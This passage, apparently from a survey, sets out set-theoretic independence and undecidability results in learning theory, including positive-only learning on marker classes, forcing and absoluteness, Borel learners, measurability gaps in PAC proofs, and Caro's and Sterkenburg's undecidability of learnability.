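Some limits on bandit theory do not involve infinite sets. Ben-David and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 result by Brukhim, Pacchiano, Dudík and Schapire that no dimension of finite character characterises bandit learnability, even for finite classes. With noiseless rewards, a finite class F has a learner in every model of ZFC, because any two functions in F differ on some arm. Pulling that arm rules out at least one of them, so after at most |F| − 1 such pulls only the true function is left. The 2025 result is therefore an obstacle to finding a general measure of how hard a class is to learn, rather than to the existence of a learner for these classes.

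### Learning from positive examples alone

In positive-only learning, every example comes from the points that the unknown target rule labels positive, but the learner's error also includes mistakes on negative points. For example, medical records list patients with a confirmed disease but seldom certify that someone does not have it. Ben-David and colleagues studied proper, deterministic learners for this problem. A deterministic learner's answer here depends only on which points it has seen and how often, not on their order, because the order is random and could take the place of coin flips.

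An improper learner can label positive only the points that lie in every rule containing the sample. This set, called the sample's closure, never includes a negative point, but it might not belong to the class.

The marker class, which is used in the independence proof, shows the difficulty. It is built from an infinite set A and a separate list of points b₁, b₂, b₃, …, called markers. The class contains every set with exactly one point, from A or from the markers, and every set hⱼ = A ∪ {bⱼ}. Its VC dimension is 2, because a point of A and a marker can receive all four combinations of labels, but no three points can receive all eight.

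Suppose the learner sees several different points of A and no marker. The target must be one of the sets hⱼ, but the sample doesn't show which. A one-point answer would miss most of the positive points. If the learner returns hⱼ and the target is a different set in the list, the learner wrongly labels bⱼ positive, and bⱼ may have a large share of the total probability.

A randomised learner can choose j at random from 1 to 2,000. At most 20 markers can each have 5% or more of the probability, so the chance of choosing one of them is at most 1%. This works however large A is, and ZFC proves that a randomised learner for the class exists. A deterministic learner has to get the same variation in j from the sample, and whether it can depends on the size of A.

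### A domain too large for any deterministic learner

To show that every deterministic learner fails when A is large enough, Ben-David and colleagues colour samples by the learner's output. For a fixed learner and sample size n, a set of n points from A gets colour 0 if the learner outputs a one-point set, and colour j if it outputs hⱼ. They look for infinitely many points of A such that all sets of n of them have the same colour, because on those points the learner's output effectively doesn't depend on its data.

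Ramsey's theorem guarantees that every infinite set contains such points when there are finitely many colours, but an infinite set may not contain them when there are infinitely many. For example, we can colour each pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s by the first position at which they differ. Three sequences can never have the same colour for all three pairs, because at any position two of them must have the same digit. There are as many of these sequences as real numbers, so a set the size of the reals is too small even for n = 2.

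Let ℶ₀ ("beth-zero") be the size of the set of whole numbers, and let ℶₖ₊₁ be the number of subsets of a set of size ℶₖ. Then ℶ₁ is the size of the reals, and ℶ_ω is the first size larger than every ℶₖ. Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1956 that if a set A has size at least ℶ_ω, then for every n and every way of colouring A's groups of n points with countably many colours, A has an infinite subset in which all groups of n points share a colour.

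Let the positive examples be drawn uniformly from N points of that subset, where N is at least 2n(n − 1), or 19,800 for n = 100. With probability at least 3/4, the n examples are all different, in which case the learner gives the answer that matches the common colour.

If the common colour is 0, let the target be h₁ and put all the probability on the N points. The learner names a single point and misses almost all the others. If the colour is j ≥ 1, let the target be hⱼ₊₁, and put half the probability on the N points and half on the marker bⱼ. This marker is negative, so it never appears in the sample, yet the learner always returns hⱼ, which labels it positive. In both cases the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 3/4. Since this holds for every n, no amount of data is enough.

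Ben-David and colleagues report that GPT-6-Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested using the Erdős–Rado theorem for this half of the proof. They developed most of the paper's other ideas themselves. Unlike the three earlier proofs, the argument does not use EMX. They also extended it to other classes on domains of size at least ℶ_ω.

### A learner that works up to the size of the reals

When A is no larger than the set of real numbers, a deterministic learner exists. It uses a fixed assignment of a different real number to each point of A and a fixed list r₁, r₂, r₃, … of the rational numbers. Given n examples, let t = n^(2/3). If a single point accounts for at least n − t of the examples, the learner returns that point alone. If it has seen a marker bⱼ, it returns hⱼ. Otherwise it goes through the list of rationals until it finds one with at least t/2 examples on each side. Such a rational exists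 because no single point accounts for n − t or more of the examples and a rational lies between any two different reals.

The learner now turns its cut into a choice of marker. If it stopped at rₘ and v examples have numbers below rₘ, it returns hⱼ with

j = 2^(m−1)·(2v − 1).

Each j comes from exactly one pair (m, v). With 1,000 examples, t is 100, so the cut must leave at least 50 examples on each side. If the learner stops at r₃ with 412 examples below it, then j = 4 × 823 = 3,292.

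The learner returns a particular hⱼ by this rule only if exactly v examples fall below one particular rational. The number of examples below a fixed cut is random and rarely equals a value chosen in advance. Ben-David and colleagues show that this probability is at most 2/√t, which is 20% for 1,000 examples and 2% for a million. Each wrong marker is therefore unlikely to be chosen, as when the learner tossed coins. The learner also misses few positive points, because its answer omits at most t of the n examples, a fraction that shrinks as n grows. Since the VC dimension is finite, roughly the same is true of the whole distribution.

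The proven guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 1/(εδ)³. For 5% error (ε = 0.05) and 1% failure probability (δ = 0.01), this is 8 billion times a constant. This number is an upper bound, and the independence proof uses only the fact that it is finite.

### Two models that disagree

For the independence result, let A have size ℵ_ω. One model of ZFC satisfies the generalised continuum hypothesis, which says that the set of all subsets of any infinite set has the next larger infinite size. In this model ℶ_ω equals ℵ_ω, so A is large enough for the colouring argument and no deterministic learner exists. Cohen's forcing method extends this model to one with more than ℵ_ω real numbers. There, A is smaller than the set of reals, so the rational-cut learner works.

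The set A and all the rules of the class are the same in both models, but the larger model adds functions, including one that assigns a different real number to each point of A. The learner needs such a function, so ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes that a deterministic learner exists. As in EMX, no dimension of finite character can characterise deterministic learnability here, because the domain and the class do not change between the models.

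A large continuum has opposite effects on the two problems. A continuum above ℵ_ω rules out an EMX learner for the finite subsets of [0, 1] because it makes the domain too big. The marker class has a domain of fixed size, and a large continuum provides enough real numbers to tell its points apart.

### Smaller domains

On any domain smaller than ℵ_ω, including every countable one, ZFC proves a general test for deterministic proper learning from positive examples. A class is learnable in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

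- Its VC dimension is finite.
- For every η > 0 there is a number M such that, for each finite non-empty sample that fits some rule, one can list M rules containing the sample so that each point outside the sample's closure lies in at most a fraction η of them.
- For each single point that lies in some rule, the closure of that point belongs to the class.

Finite VC dimension and the condition on lists are enough for randomised learners, which can pick a rule from the list at random. Deterministic learners also need the condition on single points. If all the positive probability is on one point, every sample of a given size is the same, so the learner has no variation to use.

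The proof that the conditions are sufficient uses Alice and Bob's strategy from the superset game, a strategy that exists on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω. Ben-David and colleagues group samples of a given size by Alice's message. Each group is finite because all its samples lie inside the finite set that Bob names. Within a group, they can choose the learner's answers so that each negative point is wrongly included for only a few samples, at most a number that depends only on the VC dimension. The number of possible messages grows slowly enough with sample size that such mistakes are rare overall.

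The marker class meets all three conditions whatever the size of A. The test therefore fails on every domain of size at least ℶ_ω, where the colouring argument applies. ZFC allows a gap between ℵ_ω and ℶ_ω, but the two are equal under the generalised continuum hypothesis. This theorem alone does not determine whether the test is valid for classes on the real line, because ZFC doesn't settle whether the continuum is below ℵ_ω.

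### Probabilities on uncountable sets

Like the EMX result, these independence proofs use only distributions with finite or countable support. Without this restriction, set-theoretic problems can arise even in ordinary classification with VC dimension 1.

Under the continuum hypothesis, the points of [0, 1] can be ordered as in the superset game, with only countably many before each one. Let the class contain the whole interval and, for each x, the set of points up to and including x in this ordering. Of any two of these sets, one contains the other, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the target is the whole interval, so every example is positive. A learner could return the set of points up to and including whichever example comes last in the ordering. This set fits the data perfectly, but it is countable and so has probability zero, which makes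 the error 100% for every sample size.

The usual theorem that any rule fitting enough data will predict well therefore needs measurability conditions, which exclude such orderings. Ben-David and colleagues say that their test for domains smaller than ℵ_ω extends to all distributions if the class satisfies conditions of this type and the learner's predictions are jointly measurable in the sample and the new point.

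## Can set-theoretic independence affect a guarantee about a real computer?

Set-theoretic independence cannot change what a particular program does. The models of ZFC that logicians build to vary the size of the continuum all contain the same whole numbers, and so the same computations. Independence can affect the claim that some function, of any kind, solves a learning problem over the real numbers. Proofs about real systems sometimes rely on such claims.

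### Hart's proof that no Borel learner exists

Whether the finite subsets of [0, 1] are EMX-learnable depends on the size of the continuum, but Hart showed that this dependence disappears if the learner must be Borel measurable. Borel sets are the sets built from intervals, or from boxes in higher dimensions, by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set, the inputs that the function maps into it also form a Borel set.

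In the superset game, Alice's rule for reducing m + 1 points to m works only if it is finite-to-one, meaning each message comes from finitely many sets.

Suppose first that the rule is continuous and reduces two points to one. A small change to a pair p < q cannot switch the message from the smaller point to the larger, because the message would have to jump the distance between them. We can move any pair continuously to any other without its points meeting, so Alice must always send the larger point or always send the smaller. If she always sends the larger, the message 0.7 could have come from any of the infinitely many sets {t, 0.7} with t below 0.7. The same argument works for m + 1 points, because a continuous rule always drops the point in the same position, and moving that point between its neighbours leaves the message unchanged.

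A Borel rule can be discontinuous, but it is continuous on a large set G whose complement is negligible in a topological sense. For each member of G, the rule drops the point in the same position from all nearby members of G. By a theorem of Kuratowski and Stanisław Ulam, there is a nearby set of m + 1 points that stays in G as its dropped point moves along a short interval, except at a negligible collection of locations. The infinitely many remaining locations all produce the same message, so the rule is not finite-to-one.

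The construction that turns a learner into a compression scheme preserves Borel measurability, provided Alice breaks ties by a fixed Borel rule. A Borel learner would therefore give a Borel compression rule, which is impossible. The proof uses no assumption about the size of the continuum, so ZFC proves that no Borel learner exists.

Hilton's sampling argument leads to the same conclusion. If the learner is measurable, a fresh random point of [0, 1] has zero probability of falling in the finite set that the learner outputs. The argument doesn't cover the learner that exists under the continuum hypothesis, because that learner isn't measurable, so the usual rules for calculating the probability don't apply.

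Hart concluded that the EMX paper should be titled "EMX learning is impossible". That claim is too strong under the paper's own definition, which allows arbitrary functions, but it is right for computers because they compute only Borel functions. A program that reads the digits of its inputs and then stops has read only finitely many of them, so the function it computes is Borel. The same is true even of an idealised machine that adds, multiplies and compares real numbers exactly.

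### Rationals and machine numbers

The EMX proofs use only the cardinality of the unit interval, and Hart suggested that rational numbers could label website visitors equally well. The rationals are countable, so a learner can number them and return every rational whose number is no higher than the highest in the sample. With 99 samples, the learner's expected shortfall is at most 1%, by a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved. An ordinary program can implement this learner, and the guarantee holds in every model of ZFC.

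The task is even easier on a real computer. A 64-bit number format has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so the learner can return the finite set of all of them without using any data, and its shortfall is zero.

Hart left open whether the learner for rationals is useful, and its answers can be too large to tell us much. If it numbers the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of their denominators, and the sample contains 0.137 (137/1000), the answer includes about 304,000 fractions. A ten-digit decimal can raise this to about 3 × 10¹⁹. EMX doesn't penalise large answers, so the guarantee is correct, but it gives little information about where the probability lies unless the numbering puts likely points early. Tank serial numbers do this, but an arbitrary numbering of website visitors probably does not.

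Taylor considered an intermediate domain, the computable real numbers, whose digits some program can print. There are countably many of these, so a learner exists as a function. But Taylor notes that this learner is still not an algorithm, because no program can list exactly the computable reals.

In the same mailing-list discussion as Hilton, Joe Shipman objected that EMX inputs are unrealistic because they contain an infinite amount of information. A more realistic model would stream the inputs and outputs and define learning by what happens in the limit, and Shipman thought the independence proof would not apply to it. Shipman also argued that every known problem of practical significance has a formulation that is "set-theoretically absolute".

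### What forcing leaves unchanged

A statement is absolute between two models if it has the same truth value in both. Cohen's forcing method enlarges a model of ZFC by adding sets, such as new real numbers or new functions between infinite sets, but it never adds a whole number. An arithmetical statement is only about whole numbers, so it is absolute between the original model and the enlarged one. Programs and their finite runs can be coded as whole numbers, so forcing cannot turn a program that runs forever into one that stops.

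This means that if an arithmetical statement about a program can be proved using the continuum hypothesis, it can also be proved without it. Suppose that ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together prove such a statement. Forcing can extend any model of ZFC to one in which the hypothesis holds. The statement is true in the extension, so it was already true in the original model. It is therefore true in every model of ZFC, so ZFC alone proves it, by Gödel's completeness theorem. The same argument works for the negation of the hypothesis.

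Gödel's constructible universe gives a similar result. It is the smallest part of a model that contains all the model's ordinals (the positions in its well-orderings) and satisfies the axioms. It has the same whole numbers as the full model, and the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis hold in it. Any arithmetical theorem proved using either of them can therefore be proved without them. Palma (2015), in *question /forcing/independ*, reproduces an exchange in which William Tait discusses such consequences and John Burgess adds that the principle applies "well beyond arithmetical statements".

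Burgess was referring to a theorem that Joseph Shoenfield published in 1961. It covers statements of the form "there is a real number x such that, for every real number y, A(x, y) holds", where A quantifies only over whole numbers but may refer to the digits of x and y. It also covers the negations of these statements, which begin "for every x there is a y". Bagaria and Friedman describe the result for forcing in *Generic Absoluteness*: a statement of either kind about a given real number is true in a model exactly when it is true in every forcing extension.

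This is a wide range, because one real number can encode an infinite sequence of whole numbers, and therefore a continuous function or a probability distribution on a countable set. The theorem fails if the statement has one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". Bagaria and Friedman's example is the claim that some real number lies outside the constructible universe, which is false within that universe and becomes true when forcing adds a new real number.

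### Sorting claims by their logical form

Whether forcing can change a claim about learning depends on what the claim quantifies over. In the table, a class of rules for labeling whole numbers is computable if a single program can calculate the label that each rule in the class gives to each number.

| Claim | What it quantifies over | Can forcing change its truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| This program never takes action a | Finite inputs and numbers of steps | No |
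| This algorithm, with this sample bound, learns this computable class | Rules, error levels and finite distributions | No |
| Some algorithm learns this computable class | Programs, as well as the items above | No |
| Some function learns this computable class | Single real numbers that encode learners and distributions | No, by Shoenfield's theorem |
| Some function learns this class on the real numbers | Arbitrary functions on the real numbers | For some classes |

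The claim about action a is arithmetical even if the program receives an endless stream of sensor readings. When the program acts, it has read only finitely many of them, so any violation would show up in a finite run on a finite input.

One finite calculation could refute the claim about a particular learning algorithm, just as one finite run could refute the claim about action a. The claim covers every probability distribution on the whole numbers, and there are uncountably many. But if the algorithm fails too often under one of them, it also fails too often under some nearby distribution that gives rational probabilities to finitely many points. A program can calculate the failure probability exactly for a distribution of that kind.

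If the learner can be any function, the size of the domain matters. There are only countably many finite samples of whole numbers, so one real number can encode a learner's answers to all of them. The claim then has the form "some real number (the learner) succeeds for every real number (the distribution)", which Shoenfield's theorem covers. On [0, 1] there are as many samples as real numbers, so no single real number can encode an arbitrary learner. The EMX result concerns arbitrary learners on [0, 1]. Some claims about such learners are still safe, such as PAC learnability under distributions with countable support.

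### Continuous models and hidden assumptions

One could reply that proofs in practice often use the idealisations in the last row, treating inputs and weights as real numbers, and that a theorem about arbitrary learners may rely on set-theoretic assumptions its users are unaware of.

Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, points out that textbooks usually state the fundamental theorem of PAC learning without the measurability conditions that its proof needs. In an earlier example, a learner fits every sample from a class of VC dimension 1 and still fails. That example assumed the continuum hypothesis, so one could hope that ZFC alone did not allow such failures.

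Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, showed that it does. A subset of [0, 1] is null if its total length is zero. A countable union of null sets is null, but a large enough collection of null sets can have a union that is not. They took the smallest such size and built a chain of that many null Borel sets, each containing the ones before it, whose union Y is not null. The class consists of this chain, the empty set and the whole interval. Any two of these sets are nested, so the VC dimension is 1.

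When all the positive examples lie in Y, the learner returns the first set in the chain that contains them. If the target is the whole interval, that set fits the sample but has probability zero, so its error is 100%. For a suitable distribution, every measurable event that contains all the samples that lead to this error has probability 1, whatever the sample size. The learner therefore isn't a PAC learner, although another rule might still learn the class.

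Pestov had asked the more lenient question of whether some learner always exists. Under Martin's Axiom, which follows from the continuum hypothesis but is weaker, every class of finite VC dimension has a PAC learner, as long as the rules in the class are measurable under every distribution. The learner well-orders the class and returns the first rule that fits the data. Martin's Axiom is independent of ZFC, so the known proof of this general theorem about learnability uses an axiom beyond ZFC.

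Recent papers also leave measurability assumptions unstated. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, found that published proofs for the case where no rule is perfect "often tacitly impose several measurability assumptions". *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) acknowledges in an appendix that two important steps in its main text ignored measurability.

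A reader can check a proof for set-theoretic problems by looking at its hypothesis class. None arise if the class is countable, or if every rule in it is a pointwise limit of rules from one fixed countable subclass. Pestov also gives a condition for classes indexed by a parameter t, which is that the pairs (x, t) for which rule t labels x positive must form a Borel set or a projection of one.

Standard neural networks of fixed size meet this last condition, because an explicit formula gives the output in terms of the input and the weights. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, proved more about them. In an o-minimal structure, every set of real numbers that one can define is a finite union of points and intervals, which rules out functions that oscillate forever. Kratsios and colleagues showed that this covers the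 usual layers of feedforward networks, including transformers with a fixed sequence length. Each such architecture can be learned from

N ≥ C(K + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, where C is a universal constant and K depends on the architecture but not on the distribution or the size of the weights. The theorem doesn't calculate K for particular networks, and it covers recurrent networks only up to a fixed number of steps.

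A proof can also avoid measurability assumptions about the whole class. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) requires measurability only for the learner and the losses that the proof constructs. Formalising a proof makes such requirements explicit. The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a project to formalise learning theory, treats measurability in a separate layer and shows that the fundamental theorem can be proved under a weaker condition than the usual Borel one.

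The most direct check is to restate the theorem for the finite set of numbers the machine uses. Every subset of a finite domain is measurable, so the pathological examples disappear. A network with a million 16-bit parameters can compute at most 2^16,000,000 functions. If one of them makes no errors, the bound for finite classes, whose proof involves no infinite sets, shows that about 222 million examples are enough for 5% error with a 1% probability of failure.

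These checks matter even when the final conclusion is about a program. If a proof uses the continuum hypothesis or Martin's Axiom to reach an arithmetical conclusion, absoluteness guarantees that ZFC alone also proves that conclusion. But absoluteness doesn't help when a proof leaves out a necessary measurability condition, because the theorem the proof relies on is false without that condition.

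### True statements that ZFC cannot prove

A statement about a program can be true and absolute but have no proof in ZFC. One example is the claim that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC never stops. This claim belongs in the first row of the table, so forcing cannot change its truth value, but ZFC cannot prove it if ZFC is consistent. In that case, the claim is false only in models with nonstandard whole numbers, and forcing cannot add such numbers to a model that lacks them.

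A comment on the blog post *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, by Aaronson, applies this distinction to the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The question is arithmetical, so forcing cannot change its answer. The commenter sees no reason to think it is independent of ZFC, but notes that this remains a logical possibility.

Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't let us prove any new facts about programs, but adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent does. So do many large cardinal axioms, which assert that very large infinite sets exist. A claim that a particular computable class is learnable can also be unprovable in ZFC because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, even though it involves only whole numbers.

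## Can it be decided or proved that a class is learnable?

A class of rules that label whole numbers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, whatever the size of the continuum. But it can be impossible to prove that such a class is learnable, and no program can determine for every class whether it is learnable. Caro (2021) proved both results in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, using classes whose labels an ordinary program can compute.

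### A class that is learnable if the axioms are consistent

Let F be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules of proof, and suppose that a program can list its theorems one after another. ZFC is an example. Number all the pairs of theorems 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call a pair contradictory if its first member is the negation of its second. For each sequence a of 0s and 1s that contains only finitely many 1s, define a rule

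g_a(n) = a(n) if pair number n is contradictory, and 0 otherwise.

The class G_F consists of all these rules. To find g_a(7), a program lists theorems until it has both members of pair 7, then compares their texts.

If F is consistent, no pair is contradictory, so every g_a labels everything negative and the VC dimension is 0. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement and its negation, so infinitely many pairs are contradictory. The functions g_a can label any finite set of those pair numbers in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite. G_F is therefore learnable if and only if F is consistent.

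This argument is elementary enough to carry out within F if F contains basic arithmetic. If F also proved that G_F has finite VC dimension, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system. So if F is consistent, G_F is learnable but F cannot prove it.

### A class that is learnable if a machine halts

The second construction starts from a Turing machine M, a simple mathematical model of a program, which runs without any input. For each sequence a of the same kind, let

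h_a(n) = a(n) if M has not stopped within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

If M stops after K steps, the rules in H_M can label the numbers from 0 to K − 1 in any way but must label all later numbers negative, so H_M has 2^K rules and VC dimension K. If M never stops, H_M contains every rule with finitely many positive labels, so its VC dimension is infinite.

A program can turn the text of M into a program that computes the labels in H_M. An algorithm that decided learnability from such programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Caro points out that this holds even if every input is guaranteed to describe a genuine class. Without that guarantee, the algorithm would first have to check that the input program always produces a label. That check is itself undecidable, so the result would tell us little about learning.

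The same two classes extend these results to other models of learning. In online learning, an adversary presents points one at a time, and the learner guesses each label before seeing the correct one. The adversary may choose the labels as it goes, as long as some rule in the class fits all of them. One standard of success is that the learner's mistakes never exceed a fixed limit, and a weaker one is that they are always finite in number. In teaching, a teacher chooses examples that single out the target rule. If M stops after K steps, K is both the smallest mistake limit that a learner can guarantee for H_M and the number of examples a teacher needs in the worst case. If M never stops, H_M meets none of these standards. G_F meets them all exactly when F is consistent.

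Caro also applied the method to a single rule in a well-understood class, which contains every threshold rule on the whole numbers and the zero function. The target rule labels n positive if the first n theorems of F include a contradiction. If the first contradiction appears at theorem k, the negative example k − 1 and the positive example k identify the target. If F is consistent, the target is the zero function, and no finite set of negative examples can rule out a threshold beyond them. A consistent F cannot prove that this target needs infinitely many examples.

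### One argument for every notion of learnability

Sterkenburg showed that undecidability does not depend on the details of PAC learning. The construction starts with any numbered list of computable rules, such as all the rules that give the same label to every sufficiently large number. For each program i, class i contains the rules whose numbers make program i stop when given as input. This family includes every class of rules from the list whose numbers a program can print.

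Two programs that stop on the same inputs produce the same class, so whether class i is learnable depends only on the input-output behaviour of program i. Rice's theorem then implies that if some classes in the family are learnable and others are not, no algorithm can decide which are learnable. The proof uses no property of learning, so it works for PAC learning, online learning, and any future definition of learnability.

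The result requires that both kinds of class occur in the family. If the list contains only intervals of whole numbers, every class in the family has VC dimension at most 2, so a program that always prints "yes" decides PAC learnability. The question becomes undecidable for the same family if the learner must be an algorithm that outputs a rule from the class, because some classes of intervals have no such learner.

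Rice's theorem also covers the classes H_M, with a small adjustment. Two machines with the same behaviour can take different numbers of steps to stop, which gives them different classes. But one class is finite exactly when the other is, and Caro notes that this is enough for the theorem to apply.

### From no algorithm to no proof

An undecidable family of statements must contain infinitely many that are independent of ZFC, under conditions that Poonen sets out. One program must be able to list the axioms, and another must translate each case i into a formal statement Yᵢ. Yᵢ must also be true if it is provable from the axioms and false if its negation is provable. For learnability, Yᵢ says that class i has finite VC dimension, and this last condition holds if what ZFC proves about whole numbers is true.

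Suppose that ZFC proved or disproved every Yᵢ. A program could then decide whether class i is learnable by listing the theorems of ZFC until either Yᵢ or its negation appeared. One of them would eventually appear and give the correct answer, so the program would decide the whole family. Therefore, if the family is undecidable, ZFC neither proves nor disproves at least one Yᵢ.

It cannot leave only finitely many cases open, either. If there were ten exceptions, some program would contain a table of the ten correct answers and search for proofs in all other cases. That program would decide the family, even if nobody knew what to put in the table. The same holds for any finite number of exceptions, so there must be infinitely many.

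Stronger axioms do not change this. *Undecidability in Relevant Logic* (2026) makes the same argument about a family of questions in logic and extends it to any system that includes a weak theory of arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. ZFC with large cardinal axioms is one such system. A new axiom can settle some open cases, even infinitely many, but others always remain.

If M stops, ZFC can prove it by writing out the finite run, so ZFC proves that H_M is learnable. Every learnable class in this family therefore has a proof of learnability, and the independent cases are all unlearnable. A guarantee that requires such a proof would exclude no learnable class in this family, but it would exclude G_F when G_F is learnable, because that case has no proof.

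### How far beyond the halting problem

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Call a set of cases confirmable if a program can eventually recognise every member, even if it can never rule out some of the non-members. The programs that stop are confirmable, because one can run them and wait. Logicians grade harder questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them:

- A Σ₁ question has the form "there is an x with property A", where a program can check A. Halting is an example, with x as the number of steps.
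- A Σ₂ question has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, A holds".
- A Σ₃ question has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which A holds".

A question is complete for its level if a program can translate every other question at that level into it, which makes it as hard as any of them.

We can refute the claim that a class has VC dimension below d by finding d points and 2^d rules in the class that label them in every possible way. The claim is true if no choice of points and rules does this. A class has finite VC dimension if the claim is true for some d, which makes finiteness a Σ₂ question. If we had a machine that answered every halting question, we could confirm that a class is learnable by testing d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but if the class were not learnable, the tests would never end.

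Marcus Schaefer showed in 1999 that the question is Σ₂-complete. Sterkenburg's version of the proof builds a class j for each program j, adding the next rule from a fixed list of all eventually constant rules each time program j is found to stop on another input. If program j stops on only finitely many inputs, the class is finite and so learnable. Otherwise the class contains the whole list and has infinite VC dimension. Whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is a standard Σ₂-complete question.

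Assuming again that ZFC is right about whole numbers, infinitely many learnable classes in Schaefer's family have no ZFC proof of learnability, and infinitely many unlearnable ones have no ZFC proof of unlearnability. A program can list ZFC's proofs, so the classes that ZFC proves learnable are confirmable. If only finitely many learnable classes lacked a proof, one could add them by hand, and the set of all learnable classes would be confirmable. But that set is Σ₂-complete, so it is not confirmable. Its complement is not confirmable either, so the same argument covers the unlearnable classes.

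Strong computable learnability is harder still to decide. It requires one algorithm that learns the class and another that calculates how many examples are enough. Sterkenburg proved that a class whose rules a program can list has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite and an algorithm can decide, for any sample, whether some rule in the class fits it perfectly. If a rule fits, a program can find it by going through the list. The difficulty is recognizing samples that no rule fits. There must be a program such that, for every sample, there is a time by which either a fitting rule has turned up or the program has correctly rejected the sample, which is a Σ₃ condition.

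Sterkenburg showed that the question is Σ₃-complete by using threshold rules, where the rule for i labels a number positive when it is below i. Class j contains the rule for each i on which program j stops, and also the rule that labels everything positive. A rule in the class can fit the sample "i − 1 is positive, i is negative" only if program j stops on i. The class is therefore strongly learnable only if an algorithm can decide on which inputs program j stops. Whether such an algorithm exists is a standard Σ₃-complete question. All these classes have VC dimension at most 1, so they are all learnable if the learner need not be computable.

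The result may not hold under the weaker requirement that only the learner be an algorithm. *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) constructs a class that an algorithm can learn, but the number of examples it needs grows faster than any function an algorithm can compute.

The level also depends on how the classes are described. *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Calvert, 2014) studies rules on infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which can encode points in space. A program describes each rule by gradually ruling out the sequences that do not belong to it, so finite evidence can show that a sequence lies outside a rule but may never show that it lies inside. This adds another alternation of quantifiers, and deciding whether the VC dimension is finite becomes Σ₃-complete. Calvert also reports results by Achilles Beros on an older model,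 in which a learner sees the members of a set one at a time and must eventually settle on a program that lists the set. Deciding whether a family of sets is learnable in this sense is Σ₄-complete.

### The description and the class

If F is consistent, G_F contains only the zero function. A learner for it can ignore the data and always answer "negative", and F easily proves that the class {0} is learnable. But F cannot prove that the definition of G_F describes this class. A simpler example is the number defined as 1 if F is inconsistent and 0 otherwise. If F is consistent, this number is 0, but F cannot prove this. Caro acknowledges the point and calls the result "sensitive to the representation" of G_F.

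F can prove learnability if the class is described slightly differently. Suppose a program lists the rules of G_F one by one and stops as soon as it has listed one that differs from the zero function. The program can check whether a rule differs because g_a can be positive only at the finitely many places where a has a 1. The list contains at most two different rules whether or not F is consistent, so F can prove that the listed class is learnable. By the bound for finite classes, 106 examples are enough for 5% error with a 1% probability of failure. If F is consistent, the program never stops, and the class it lists is exactly G_F.

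F can also handle finite parts of the original description. If none of the first million pairs of theorems is contradictory, F can verify this and prove that every rule in G_F labels the numbers below a million negative. The unprovable claim is about all whole numbers at once.

Another remedy is to add the axiom "F is consistent", from which the learnability of G_F follows immediately. The enlarged system still has a class, built from its own theorems, that it cannot prove learnable. But F's inability to prove G_F learnable seems unlikely to matter to anyone who relies on F. If F were inconsistent, it would prove every class learnable, even those that are not, so its proofs would be worthless as guarantees. Anyone who accepts that a class is learnable because F proves it is therefore already assuming that F is consistent, which implies that G_F is learnable.

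In the undecidability result, H_M is learnable only when it is finite, and Caro left open whether the question remains undecidable for infinite classes. For VC dimension it does, as a simple modification shows. Adding to every H_M all the rules that label exactly one number positive makes every class infinite. The added rules have VC dimension 1, and the union of two classes of finite VC dimension also has finite VC dimension, so the enlarged class is learnable exactly when M halts.

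The results depend on how a class is described, but they still matter because a program that tests classes has only descriptions to work with. If a class is supplied as code, it may not be possible to tell from the code whether the class is simple or highly complex. This limit applies to a general test for arbitrary code, and the designer of a learning system usually has more information than the code alone.

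### Classes used in practice

No class in practical use is known to behave like G_F. Calvert lists several standard classes known to be learnable, including half-spaces (the points on one side of a line or plane), convex polygons with a fixed number of sides, and logical formulas made of clauses of limited length. The framework in which learnability is Σ₃-complete covers them all, yet each has an ordinary proof that it is learnable.

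The proof that half-planes have VC dimension 3 takes only a few lines. Half-planes can label three points that are not on a line in every possible way, but they cannot do this for any four points. There are two main cases. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no half-plane contains the three corners without the inner point. If the points form a quadrilateral, no half-plane contains two opposite corners without containing one of the other two.

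Kratsios and colleagues showed that the usual neural networks of fixed size are also learnable, because they are definable in an o-minimal structure. *Neural Network Learning and Quantum Gravity* (2024) distinguishes learnability from the question of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about such a structure. The proof of learnability doesn't depend on decidability, which can be very hard to establish.

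There is also some evidence that the strange examples have to be artificial. In *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024) observed that the known classes that are PAC learnable but have no learning algorithm depend on an arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. They called a class natural, roughly, if facts about it stay the same when every program gains access to the same powerful source of extra answers. They proved that if a natural class is PAC learnable and a program can list its rules, then an algorithm can learn it. This doesn't show that natural classes always have proofs of learnability, but G_F is artificial in the same way as the known examples, since its definition refers to a numbering of theorems.

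Caro concludes that, in practice, people usually choose a class from a library of those already known to be learnable. There is no generic way to enlarge the library, so each new type of class needs its own argument. Experiments can also supplement the description of a class. Vladimir Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed in 1994 to estimate an effective VC dimension by measuring how a learner's errors change with the amount of training data, though such an estimate is not a proof.

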